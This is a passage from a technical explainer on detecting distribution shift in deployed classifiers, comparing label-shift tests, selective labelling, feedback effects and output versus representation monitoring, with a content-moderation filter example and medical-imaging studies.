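| Unchanged | Changed | Altered inputs, a pipeline fault, or a new model or threshold | Which of these it was |
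| Changed | Unchanged | New labelling, a kind of harm that the filter misses, or feedback from predictions to outcomes | Which of these it was |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No large change in either distribution | Errors that cancel out, and small changes |

When the flagged share and the true share of harmful messages have both changed, the sizes of the changes matter. Suppose the classifier now flags 30.5% of messages. If moderators find that 30% are harmful, the old error rates would produce that same flagged share, which is consistent with label shift. If they find that 20% are harmful, the old rates would produce a flagged share of only 22%, so something else must account for the other 8.5 points. Even an exact match doesn't prove label shift, because sensitivity and the false positive rate can change in ways that offset each other.

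A higher false positive rate changes the distribution of predicted labels but not of true labels, whether the cause is a software fault or new slang.

**Only the true labels changed.** Suppose a new kind of scam replaces harmless messages that made up 5% of the total, and the filter flags these scams only as often as it flags harmless messages. The harmful share rises from 10% to 15% and sensitivity falls from 90% to 62%, but the flagged share stays at 13.5%. A stricter moderation policy could produce the same figures without any change in what people post. Moderators can tell the two apart by relabelling a sample of old messages, because under a stricter policy more of those would count as harmful too.

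An unchanged label distribution does not prove that the population and the model are unchanged. If the filter's sensitivity halved to 45% and its false positive rate doubled to 10%, it would still flag 4.5% + 9% = 13.5% of messages at a prevalence of 10%, but its accuracy would drop from 94.5% to 85.5%. A test on only a hundred labelled messages would also miss many real changes.

### When only flagged messages get labels

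Many platforms send moderators only the messages the filter flags, which is sometimes enough to tell whether prevalence or the false positive rate has risen. In the 30.5% example, about 18 of 20 flagged messages would be harmful if prevalence had risen, but only about 6 if the false positive rate had. Reviewing 20 flagged messages distinguishes the two explanations about as well as reviewing 100 random ones.

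Reviews of flagged messages would not reveal the new scam. Precision would be 68.5% instead of 66.7%, and moderators would need thousands of reviews to notice the difference. Meanwhile, the harmful share of unflagged messages would have risen from 1.2% to 6.6%. In 2025, Meta began publishing the precision of its removals, which was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. This measure covers only removed content, so it can stay high while the system misses increasing amounts of harmful content.

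*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of selective labels from medical testing, lending, hiring and content moderation. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects them with verification bias, which medical researchers have studied since at least 1983. If only patients who look ill get the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong.

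The remedy is to label some unflagged cases as well and weight the two groups by size:

harmful share = flagged share × harmful share among flagged + unflagged share × harmful share among unflagged

For the new scam this gives 0.135 × 0.685 + 0.865 × 0.066 = 15%, the correct figure. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a similar design to audit labels assigned by a language model. A person reads every record that the model marks as positive or ambiguous, every record where another data field conflicts with the model's label, and a random sample of the rest. The share of labels that the person overturns in that sample is then used to correct the results for the records nobody read.

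When errors are very rare, a random sample wastes most of the labelling effort. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing cases into groups, sampling more heavily where errors are more likely, and using weights to correct for the uneven sampling. For the filter, that could mean oversampling messages just below the flagging threshold. But the new scam would score like ordinary harmless messages, so the sample also needs a reasonable share of low-scoring messages.

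### When predictions change the outcomes

Feng and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Staff respond with fluids or drugs, and the pressure never falls. The records can't show whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked.

Suppose the model has the message filter's error rates and 100 of 1,000 patients would have an episode without treatment. The model flags 135 patients, including 90 of those 100. Treatment prevents 60 of the 90 episodes, so the hospital records 40 episodes instead of 100. Prevalence seems to have fallen from 10% to 4%, precision from 67% to 22% and sensitivity from 90% to 75%, although neither the model nor its predicted-label distribution has changed. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective such a system is, the faster its performance will appear to decline.

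Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives the example of a lender that charges high-risk borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default and so confirms the prediction. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a change in how people act on predictions can cause concept shift and alter a model's error rates. So if a hospital starts treating more of the flagged patients, it could set off an alarm on true labels even though neither the patients nor the model had changed.

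Feedback and selective labels can occur together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which every model in a certain range accepts only people whose label is positive. An operator using one of these models would never see a negative label, however common negatives were among the people it rejected.

Statistically, the best solution is to withhold predictions from a random subset of patients and see what happens to them, but Feng and colleagues note that this raises ethical problems. The alternative is to adjust for treatment with methods from causal inference, which require strong assumptions to hold throughout the monitoring period.

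Message moderation is easier in one respect, because removing a message doesn't change whether it broke the rules. A moderator can still judge it, preferably without knowing whether the filter flagged it. But the filter does affect later messages. If it deters spammers and the harmful share halves to 5%, the flagged share falls to 9.3% and precision drops from 67% to 49%, even though the filter is no worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

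Meta reports that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after the company deployed language models to close gaps in enforcement. Since people no longer see what Meta removes, better detection lowers prevalence even if users post as much nudity as before.

### Checking the label-shift assumption with scores

Even before any new labels arrive, an operator can check whether a change in the scores is compatible with label shift. Under label shift, as *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) explains, the reference and the new data are mixtures of the same class-wise distributions in different proportions. Let F₁(z) and F₀(z) be the shares of harmful and harmless reference messages that score z or less. The same share in the window must then be

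F(z) = π · F₁(z) + (1 − π) · F₀(z)

with a single prevalence π that works for every score z. Vaz and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Find the π that brings the mixture closest to the window's scores. The remaining gap, for example the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the test statistic, T.
2. Simulate many reference samples and windows for which label shift holds, using smoothed versions of the two reference distributions and the estimated prevalence.
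3. Calculate T for each simulation. The p-value is the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as the observed gap.

This test checks whether label shift is plausible, which Lipton and colleagues assume when they test whether prevalence has changed.

Hard labels are almost useless for telling the two explanations apart. With the filter's error rates unchanged, some mix of the two classes would produce any flagged share between 5% and 90%, so a change in the mix fits 30.5% perfectly, whatever caused it. Dividing the scores into three bands can distinguish the explanations. The table assumes that the extra false positives all score between 0.5 and 0.9.

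| Score | Harmful, reference | Harmless, reference | Window if prevalence rises | Window if false positives rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10% | 95% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20% | 4% | 8.8% | 22.6% |
| Above 0.9 | 70% | 1% | 21.7% | 7.9% |

If prevalence has risen, a mixture with π = 30% fits all three bands. If false positives have risen, the best-fitting mixture has π = 21% and still leaves a gap of 7.6 points, which would be easy to detect in a window of 500 messages.

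Passing the test does not prove label shift. Suppose users start quoting abusive messages to complain about them, and these harmless quotations make up 20% of traffic and get the same scores as real abuse. The scores then look exactly as they would if 30% of messages were harmful, although the true share is 10%. Vaz and colleagues describe an extreme case where every new case scores like an old positive one whatever its class, and the mixture fits with π = 1. In their simulations, the test kept to its 5% false alarm rate and usually detected violations, but its power dropped sharply near such cases. A rejection is therefore more informative than a pass, though in a very large window even a trivial violation can cause a rejection.

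### Testing each component of the joint distribution

Once true labels from deployment are available, the operator can find out which part of the joint distribution has changed. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, test five distributions separately: inputs and labels together, inputs alone, labels alone, inputs within each class, and labels given the input. Their method, DetectShift, measures each change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes the sizes comparable because the parts add up in two ways:

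KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

To estimate the total divergence, they train a classifier to tell new cases from reference cases using both input and label. Its output estimates q(x, y)/p(x, y) for each case, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over new cases gives the total. A second classifier that sees only the inputs gives KL(x), and comparing class proportions gives KL(y). Subtracting each of these from the total gives the two conditional terms.

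The table applies the formulas to the 30.5% example, with the filter's flag standing in for the whole message.

| Component | Prevalence rises | False positive rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Flag and label together, KL(x, y) | 0.1537 | 0.1844 |
| Flag alone, KL(x) | 0.0965 | 0.0965 |
| Label given flag, KL(y\|x) | 0.0572 | 0.0879 |
| Label alone, KL(y) | 0.1537 | 0 |
| Flag within each class, KL(x\|y) | 0 | 0.1844 |

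The flags alone give the same value in both columns. The last two rows separate the explanations completely, and both require true labels.

DetectShift computes its p-values with permutation tests. To test whether the inputs within a class have changed, it shuffles within each class. To test whether the labels given the input have changed, it draws artificial labels from a fitted model of p(y|x), so the false alarm rate is only as reliable as that model.

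In one experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues created pure label shift in two image collections and a set of product reviews. Except when the shift was very small, DetectShift correctly detected a change in every component except the distribution of inputs within each class. In another experiment, they gradually mixed digits from a second collection into MNIST. The inputs changed, but neither the class proportions nor the distribution of labels given the input did. They therefore reweighted the training data for covariate shift, which improved a simple classifier's predictions.

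Maia Polo and colleagues also applied DetectShift to monthly credit data from Brazil between August 2019 and May 2020, where the label was whether a person would fall at least 30 days behind on a debt within three months. The inputs drifted from the start. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, a larger part of the total change came from the labels and their relation to the inputs. They suggest that longer payment terms and lower interest rates were responsible, but call this speculation. DetectShift can detect a change in p(y|x), but explaining this one requires knowing what lenders did that spring.

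## Whether outputs can stand in for inputs

A fixed filter gives the same message the same score every time, so if the distribution of messages stays the same, the distributions of scores and labels do too. Lipton and colleagues state this as the last step in a chain of implications:

p(x, y) = q(x, y) ⟹ p(x) = q(x) ⟹ p(ŷ) = q(ŷ)

If nobody has altered the model or its threshold, a real change in the predicted-label distribution, as opposed to sampling variation, proves that the inputs have changed.

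Neither implication holds in reverse. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can change while the input distribution stays the same, which is called pure concept shift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested standard input monitors on this kind of shift by gradually weakening the link between how much a mental-health condition interferes with work and whether the person gets treatment. The classifier became much worse, but none of the monitors detected the change reliably. Across all 22 input features, they raised occasional alarms. These alarms also occurred before the drift began and did not become more common as it grew. Monitoring the outputs would not have helped either. Solozobov accordingly treats feature monitoring as evidence that the model still faces the population it was built for, but not that its predictions are reliable.

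The inputs can also change while the outputs keep their distribution. Suppose an election begins and half of all harmless messages are now about politics. If the filter flags 5% of these too, the flagged share stays at 13.5%. The share could stay the same even if the flagged messages were completely different from before. An adversary who chooses the inputs can change them without changing the outputs, so Rabanser and colleagues do not offer output tests as a defence against attacks.

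Label shift is the exception, since it always changes the predicted-label distribution if the confusion matrix is invertible.

### What each step discards

A neural network turns an input into a label in several steps, and each can discard information. The table shows these steps for one X-ray in a network that Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They monitored the network's predictions for five findings, such as an enlarged heart.

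| Stage | Numbers per X-ray | Changes lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50,176 | |
| Representation | 1,024 | Differences between images that the network represents identically |
| Logits | 5 | Changes in the representation to which the last layer gives no net weight |
| Scores | 5 | None here, but some networks lose a shift common to all logits |
| Hard labels | 5, each yes or no | Changes in a score that do not cross the threshold |

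The representation is the list of features that the network computes just before its last layer. The last layer multiplies these features, h, by a matrix of weights, W, and adds constants, b. The results are the logits, the raw numbers from which the network calculates its scores:

z = W · h + b

Suppose the message filter had only three features, measuring threats, insults and length, and its logit were 2 × threats + 1 × insults + 0 × length − 3. Changing only the length would not change the logit. Neither would lowering threats by one unit and raising insults by two, even though the kind of abuse would be different. The X-ray network has 1,024 features and five logits, so changes in 1,019 independent directions do not affect the logits. These directions span the null space of W.

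Converting logits to scores loses more information in some types of network than in others. If the classes exclude each other, the network usually applies the softmax function, which makes the scores add up to one. Adding the same number to every logit then doesn't change the scores. The X-ray network instead converts each logit separately with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This loses nothing in principle, but it squeezes high values together, so that logits of 5 and 8 become scores of 0.993 and 0.9997. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the same result on the logits as on the scores because it uses only their order, but a test that compares averages can give different results.

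Thresholding discards the most obvious information, such as a drop in scores from 0.95 to 0.6 when scammers reword their messages. No later test can recover information that an earlier step discarded, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference and the window never increases from one step to the next.

### Why an output test can need less data

Discarding information can still make a test more sensitive if most of that information is noise. Lipton and colleagues argue for testing predictions partly because two-sample tests become much harder as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose, for example, that a shift raises the average of one of many independent features, and an input test sums the squared differences in all the averages, each measured in standard errors. The table gives the number of cases this test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level, relative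 to testing only the changed feature.

| Features in the input test | Relative number of cases | Smallest change in the score at which an output test needs fewer cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 69% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 26% |

The last column gives the change in the average score as a percentage of the change in the feature, with both in standard deviations. With 1,000 features, the output test needs less data than the input test if the average score moves by more than about a quarter as much as the changed feature. But if it moves by only a tenth as much, the output test needs almost seven times as many cases as the input test, and 100 times as many as a test of the changed feature alone.

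Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, give two reasons to monitor the outputs of medical image classifiers: the outputs have far fewer dimensions than the images, and many changes in the images make no difference to the model. But they also note that a change in the images can reduce accuracy without changing the output distribution.

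### The "Failing Loudly" benchmark

The experiments that Rabanser and colleagues presented in 2019 did much to establish output tests. The researchers used the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, and created shifts by adding noise, rotating, moving or enlarging images, making adversarial changes, and removing images of one class. Most shifts came in three strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected at the 5% significance level.

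| What the test compared | 100 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores | 47% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 72% |
| Principal components | 36% | 63% |
| Features from an untrained network | 33% | 77% |
| Hard labels | 22% | 57% |

Principal components are the combinations of pixels that vary most between images. The hard labels did worst at both sample sizes in the table, which shows how much thresholding can reduce performance.

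Part of the scores' advantage came from the correction for multiple tests. Testing ten scores separately requires p < 0.005 for each, while testing the 784 pixels of an MNIST image separately requires p < 0.00006. The scores had no advantage when Rabanser and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs no such correction. With 1,000 images, MMD detected 50% of shifts when applied to the scores, 55% when applied to raw pixels and 61% when applied to the untrained network's features.

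The scores also did poorly at detecting the removal of images from one class, the shift that should in theory suit them best, because the samples were too small. If the reference contained all 10,000 validation images, the corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need the gaps shown below to detect a shift. Removing one of ten classes entirely opens a gap of about 10 percentage points, removing half of it about 5 points, and removing a tenth of it about 1 point.

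| New images | Gap needed | Removals large enough to detect | Detection rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 points | None | 7% |
| 500 | 7.9 points | Whole class | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | Whole class | 40% |
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | Whole class or half | 70% |

Lipton and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the outputs will change, but not that a small sample is enough to detect the change. The best feature test did no better overall, detecting 30% of these removals with 1,000 images.

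Some shifts were detectable but harmless. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, using views from 0° to 175° as the reference and views from 180° to 355° as the new data. The tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The researchers also found a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

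The benchmark contained many shifts that make images harder to recognise, so it is not surprising that a classifier's scores often changed. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, tested shifts less related to the task. Their classifier told squares, ellipses and hearts apart with 100% accuracy, and they changed the size or position of the shapes. Hard labels never revealed these shifts, whatever the sample size, and scores revealed them only sometimes, with large samples. Principal components and random projections of the pixels worked better for changes in position. But when the researchers removed images of one class, the scores revealed the shift and these input representations did not.

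Wijaya and colleagues suggest that a classifier keeps little beyond what it needs for its task. For hard labels, this follows from accuracy. A perfect classifier's predicted labels are the true labels, so their distribution changes only if the class proportions do. Improving a classifier therefore makes its labels better for detecting changes in class proportions, but can make them worse for detecting other changes in the inputs.

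Their own method trains a network to predict named properties, such as size and position, and uses these to predict the shape. Testing the predicted properties detected both kinds of shift and identified which property had changed. But someone has to choose and label those properties beforehand, and a change in a property nobody thought of could still go unnoticed.

### Medical images

The same pattern appears in medical images. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared output and feature tests on two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms and one of retinal photographs. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia and diabetic eye disease and to classify breast density. They then resampled the images to change the prevalence of disease, the share of women, the mix of scanners or the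 mix of sources, and repeated each comparison 200 times.

The output test was the one Rabanser and colleagues had used on scores. The feature tests passed the images through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, then reduced the features to 32 principal components and applied MMD.

For changes in prevalence, the output test was clearly the best. With 1,000 images, the feature tests detected less than half of these shifts on average. The results were very different for shifts in the images themselves:

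- **Share of women in chest X-rays:** the output test detected under 5% of shifts, which is no better than chance.
- **Scanners in mammograms:** with 250 examinations, the output test detected 25% of shifts, while every feature test detected at least 80%, except the one whose encoder had random weights.

The choice of encoder mattered too. Two encoders trained on labelled images, one for the diagnostic task and the other for recognising everyday objects, could not detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in one X-ray collection, even in large samples. Self-supervised encoders, which are trained on images without labels, detected an average of 85% of changes in the share of women with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. An encoder trained on everyday photographs sometimes worked better than one trained on medical images, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

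Training a network for a diagnosis tends to make it discard details such as the patient's sex before the last layer, so monitoring the deployed classifier's features can only partly replace monitoring the images.

Some scanner changes affect outputs. The Google mammography system, for example, had different callback rates on older and newer machines. Whether an output test detects a new scanner therefore depends on how the particular classifier responds to it.

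Because the kind of shift isn't known in advance, Roschewitz and colleagues combined both tests into one detector. For a classifier with C classes, the scores give C p-values and the features give one. The detector reports a shift if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/(C + 1), a threshold that corrects for making C + 1 comparisons. With 1,000 images, it detected over 80% of shifts in nearly every setting.

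Adding the feature test makes the output test only slightly less sensitive. For a two-class model with 2,000 reference images and a window of 500, the gap between score distributions needed to trigger an alarm rises from about 7.4 to 7.7 percentage points. False alarm rates stayed around 5%, except on mammograms, where they were somewhat higher for both the output test and the combined detector.

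### Identifying the type of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues also used the two tests to work out what had changed. Their definition of prevalence shift keeps p(y|x) the same, but the procedure relies on the standard assumption that p(x|y) stays the same:

1. Run the combined detector, and stop if it finds no shift.
2. Estimate the new class proportions from the scores, assuming label shift.
3. Resample the reference data so that they have these proportions.
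4. Compare the features of the resampled reference and the window. If they no longer differ significantly, report a prevalence shift.
5. If the features still differ, compare the scores. If the scores differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift, meaning that both prevalence and the images have changed. Otherwise, report a covariate shift.

Suppose the message filter's flagged share rises from 13.5% to 30.5% because harmful messages now make up 30% of traffic. Resampling the reference to contain 30% harmful messages should then make its features and scores match the window's, and the procedure reports a prevalence shift. If the share rises instead because the filter has begun to flag harmless slang with moderate scores, no mixture of the old classes fits the new scores. The features and scores therefore still differ after resampling, and the procedure reports a covariate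 shift.

| Type of shift | Images in window | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Share of women | 500 | Over 90% at all but one level of shift |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 85% |

The procedure's accuracy on mixed shifts varied between datasets. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified combined changes in prevalence and the share of women 97% of the time in one X-ray collection, but only 75% of the time in the other. When prevalence changed along with the scanner or source, it was correct 100% of the time for retinal photographs, 79% for mammograms and 77% for X-rays.

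These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but the reasoning in the last step can fail. For instance, harmless quotations that score like real abuse change the features of the messages, but resampling makes the scores match, so the procedure would report a mixed shift although the harmful share had not risen. It can also miss a rise in prevalence if new slang changes the scores at the same time, because the scores still differ after resampling and the procedure reports only a covariate shift.

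Small windows can also cause the procedure to misclassify a mixed shift as a prevalence shift. Its fourth step treats the lack of a significant difference in features as evidence that the images are unchanged, but a small window may contain too few images to detect a difference. This may be one reason the procedure identified mixed shifts more accurately as the windows grew.

The procedure also has no category for concept shift, and it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records of scanners and patient characteristics where a hospital has them. They created every shift in their experiments by resampling existing datasets, so the results do not show how well the procedure handles a gradual change in a working hospital.

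### Why other studies favour outputs

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) reached a seemingly different conclusion about retinal photographs. They used 130,486 images from California and a classifier that graded diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. They compared the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's outputs with a feature test based on MMD and with a domain classifier, a network trained to tell new images from reference images.

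When all the new patients had other conditions, such as cataracts, the output test detected the shift every time with 100 images. The feature test detected it 40% of the time with 100 images and needed 500 to detect it every time. The output test needed about 50 images to detect photographs of very poor quality, and the feature test needed 200.

One reason for the difference is that the studies used different feature tests. Roschewitz and colleagues used encoders already trained on large image collections. In the retinal study, Koch and colleagues' feature test had to learn how to compare images from limited samples of new and reference photographs, often 1,000 of each. They also reduced the photographs from 512 × 512 to 96 × 96 pixels to save memory. The lower resolution was not the main problem, because their domain classifier usually beat the feature test at that same resolution. They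 suspect that researchers know less about how to train such a feature test than about how to train an ordinary classifier.

The studies also tested different shifts. Koch and colleagues replaced the whole population with one subgroup. Patients with other conditions affected the classifier's predictions, with a sensitivity of 82% for them and 58% for the rest. But sensitivity was 66% for both men and women, and the output test could not detect a change to only female patients. In both studies, therefore, the classifier's outputs were a poor indicator of patients' sex.

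The domain classifier did best overall. With 500 training images and a window of 500, it detected shifts in image quality and other conditions every time. It was also the only method to detect the change to female patients, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so and succeeded only 79% of the time. An output test needs no training on new data, so an operator can use it from the first day.

Input tests can also miss a shift because the model they use is too simple. When Koch and colleagues replaced the domain classifier's 50-layer network with one of four convolutional layers, its detection rate with 500 test images fell from 100% to 18% for a shift in image quality.

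Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, also found that outputs worked well. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital system between 2016 and 2020. They applied MMD to 512 features from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images), to a classifier's predictions for 14 findings, and to both together.

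The simulated shifts added patients of a particular age, sex, hospital or other group, usually with 4,000 images in each sample. Monitoring the features and outputs together was generally more sensitive than monitoring the features alone, but monitoring the outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as monitoring both.

These outputs contained more information than those of a classifier that detects only pneumonia. Age, for example, is related to many of the 14 findings, so a change in patients' ages can change how common the findings are. The autoencoder may also have been a weaker input monitor than the self-supervised encoders at Imperial College. The study did not test these explanations separately.

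Sensitivity varied widely between patient groups. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in inpatients or patients over 65 only when they reached 30%. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase in male patients only at 40%, and with 500 images it missed even a 50% increase. Kore and colleagues could not explain these differences. They warn that a monitor could protect some groups better than others, and that a small hospital might need months to collect enough X-rays.

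The study included one natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19. The combined test detected it after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC hardly changed. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random case with a finding higher than a random case without it. Because the experiment used the combined test, it does not show whether the features or the outputs revealed the shift.

Detecting a large shift in the inputs does not always require a large sample. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to others. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. A Cramér–von Mises test on features from just before the classifier's last layer detected that shift in most windows of 16 images. This test resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov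 test but adds up the gaps between the two cumulative distribution curves instead of taking the largest. Other tests needed windows of 32 or 64 images.

### Changes that leave the outputs intact

In October 2026, Badea and colleagues published a more direct test of what output monitoring can miss. They used two chest X-ray networks and changed the representations in ways that could not affect any output. They started with the direction in which the reference representations varied most, v, and removed the part that the last layer would use:

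v_null = v − Wᵀ · (W · Wᵀ)⁺ · W · v

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse. Since W · v_null = 0, adding any multiple of v_null to a representation leaves every logit, and therefore every score and label, unchanged. Adding v_null at three strengths in both networks changed none of their 18 outputs by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, a difference due to rounding.

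With samples of 200 images, an MMD test on 64 principal components of the representation detected all six changes, while an MMD test on the five logits detected none. Measured by MMD, the six changes ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of the 30 ordinary image changes in the same study, so they were not unusually large.

Badea and colleagues altered the representations directly, so real X-rays may not produce exactly these changes. But they also found that for a typical change to an image, about 87% of the squared change in the representation lay in directions that the last layer discards, which do not affect the five logits. The other 13% is far more than the 0.5% expected if images changed the representation in random directions, so the changes had some relevance to the task.

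The 30 image changes covered ten types, such as brightness, blur, rotation and noise, each at three levels. The representation test raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of network and image change, and the logit test in 52%. For the mildest changes, the rates were 90% and 45%. When nothing had changed, both tests raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of windows, so false alarms don't explain the representation test's higher detection rate.

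None of the 30 conditions changed the prevalence of disease, the kind of shift on which output tests did best at Imperial College. The alarm rates therefore apply only to changes in image quality.

A representation test can also miss changes. When Badea and colleagues moved the representations in a direction outside the 64 principal components, the test did not detect it. They also repeated the study with two other networks, making the smallest change to the representation that would add the same amount to all five logits. At the two larger strengths, the logit test detected the change in both networks, but the representation test detected it in neither. The representations had changed, as the one-way implication requires, but the test compared many dimensions at once and the change was too small to stand out among them.

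### Which signals predict harm

Badea and colleagues next asked whether a larger signal meant a larger loss of performance. They measured performance mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. For each signal, they fitted a formula to nine types of image change on one network, then used it to predict how much the Brier score would increase for the tenth type on the other network.

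The change in the average predicted probability gave the best predictions, with an average error of 0.0068. Always predicting the average increase from the training data gave an error of 0.0148, and the two representation signals did no better. After correction for multiple comparisons, only three signals, all from the outputs, beat both of the study's simple baselines.

The ranking of the signals depended on the performance measure. In the table, each number is a signal's prediction error divided by the error from always predicting the average, so a value below 1 is better than that baseline. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

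| Signal | Brier score | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Average logit | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Average representation | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on representation | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The average probability was the best signal for the Brier score and the worst of these five for the other two measures. One reason is that AUC depends only on how the cases rank. If every logit for a finding rises by the same amount, the average probability rises and the Brier score can get worse, but the ranking and the AUC stay the same. The average probability is also closely linked to the Brier score partly because both are calculated from the predicted probabilities.

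MMD on the representation best predicted losses in AUC and F1, but MMD on the probabilities was almost as good for AUC. Of the three output signals in the table, only MMD on the probabilities did better than the average on all three measures. The results therefore show that the best summary of the outputs depends on which kind of performance matters, but they do not show that predicting a loss of AUC requires input monitoring. Only the Brier score comparison was part of the planned statistical analysis.

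The first two networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. The two additional networks reached 0.77. With these, the representation test again detected all six changes that left the outputs intact, and the logit test detected none. The average probability again predicted the Brier score best, but this time the representation signals also did better than always predicting the average score. All the image changes were artificial, so it is still unknown how well any signal predicts harm from a real change of scanner or hospital.

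Badea and colleagues recommend monitoring representations, outputs and delayed true labels, and responding differently to changes in each. If only the representations change, the operator should check the scanners, image processing and source of the images. The operator should withdraw or recalibrate the model only if the outputs or true labels provide further evidence, or if a rule agreed in advance calls for it.

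They also found that seven of the 18 outputs in the two public networks, including those for emphysema and hernia, were constant because their weights in the last layer were effectively zero. Monitoring these outputs can never reveal a shift, but operators can check for them before deployment. If an operator tested all 18 outputs separately with a Bonferroni correction, including the seven constant ones would lower the significance threshold for the other 11 from 0.0045 to 0.0028, making real changes harder to detect.

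## What a label shift does and does not say about performance

When a monitor raises an alarm and further checks point to label shift, the operator still has to work out whether the filter is performing worse. Under strict label shift this takes only arithmetic, but in general no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine it.

### Accuracy under strict label shift

The recall of a class is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly. For the message filter, recall is 90% for harmful messages and 95% for harmless ones. Label shift changes neither figure, so the new accuracy is an average of the old recalls, weighted by the new class proportions:

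accuracy = Σ q(y) · recall(y)

The sum runs over all classes, however many there are. For the filter:

| Harmful share | Flagged share | Accuracy | Precision | Harmful messages missed, per 1,000 | Harmless messages flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 94.9% | 26.9% | 2 | 49 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 10 | 45 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 50 | 25 |

When the harmful share rises from 2% to 50%, accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, while precision more than triples. A large label shift can therefore greatly change the moderators' work while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. At a 2% harmful share, moderators spend nearly three quarters of their time on false alarms.

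Accuracy is stable here because it is a weighted average of the two recalls, which are close together. A filter with 60% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would drop from 98.2% accuracy to 79.5% over the same shift. An operator can see this risk in the confusion matrix before any shift happens.

At a harmful share of 2%, the filter is even less accurate than one that flagged nothing, which would score 98%.

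The same formula works when errors are weighted by severity, with each class's average weighted error in place of its recall. If missing a harmful message is five times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the errors in 1,000 messages are equivalent to 59 false alarms when 2% of the messages are harmful, 95 at 10% and 275 at 50%. The framework for evaluating classifiers in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) includes both the relative severity of the two errors and a distribution over the conditions in which the classifier might be used.

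*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that under label shift, labelled reference data and unlabelled new data are enough to estimate such effects on performance. The operator takes the error rates from the reference data and uses them to estimate the new prevalence from the predictions. In the week when the filter flagged 17% of messages, the estimated prevalence was 14.1%, which implies an accuracy of 94.3% and a precision of 74.7%. The true prevalence could have been anywhere from about 10% to 18%. If the error rates are exact, accuracy was between 94.1% and 94.5%, but precision could have been anywhere from 67% to 80%.

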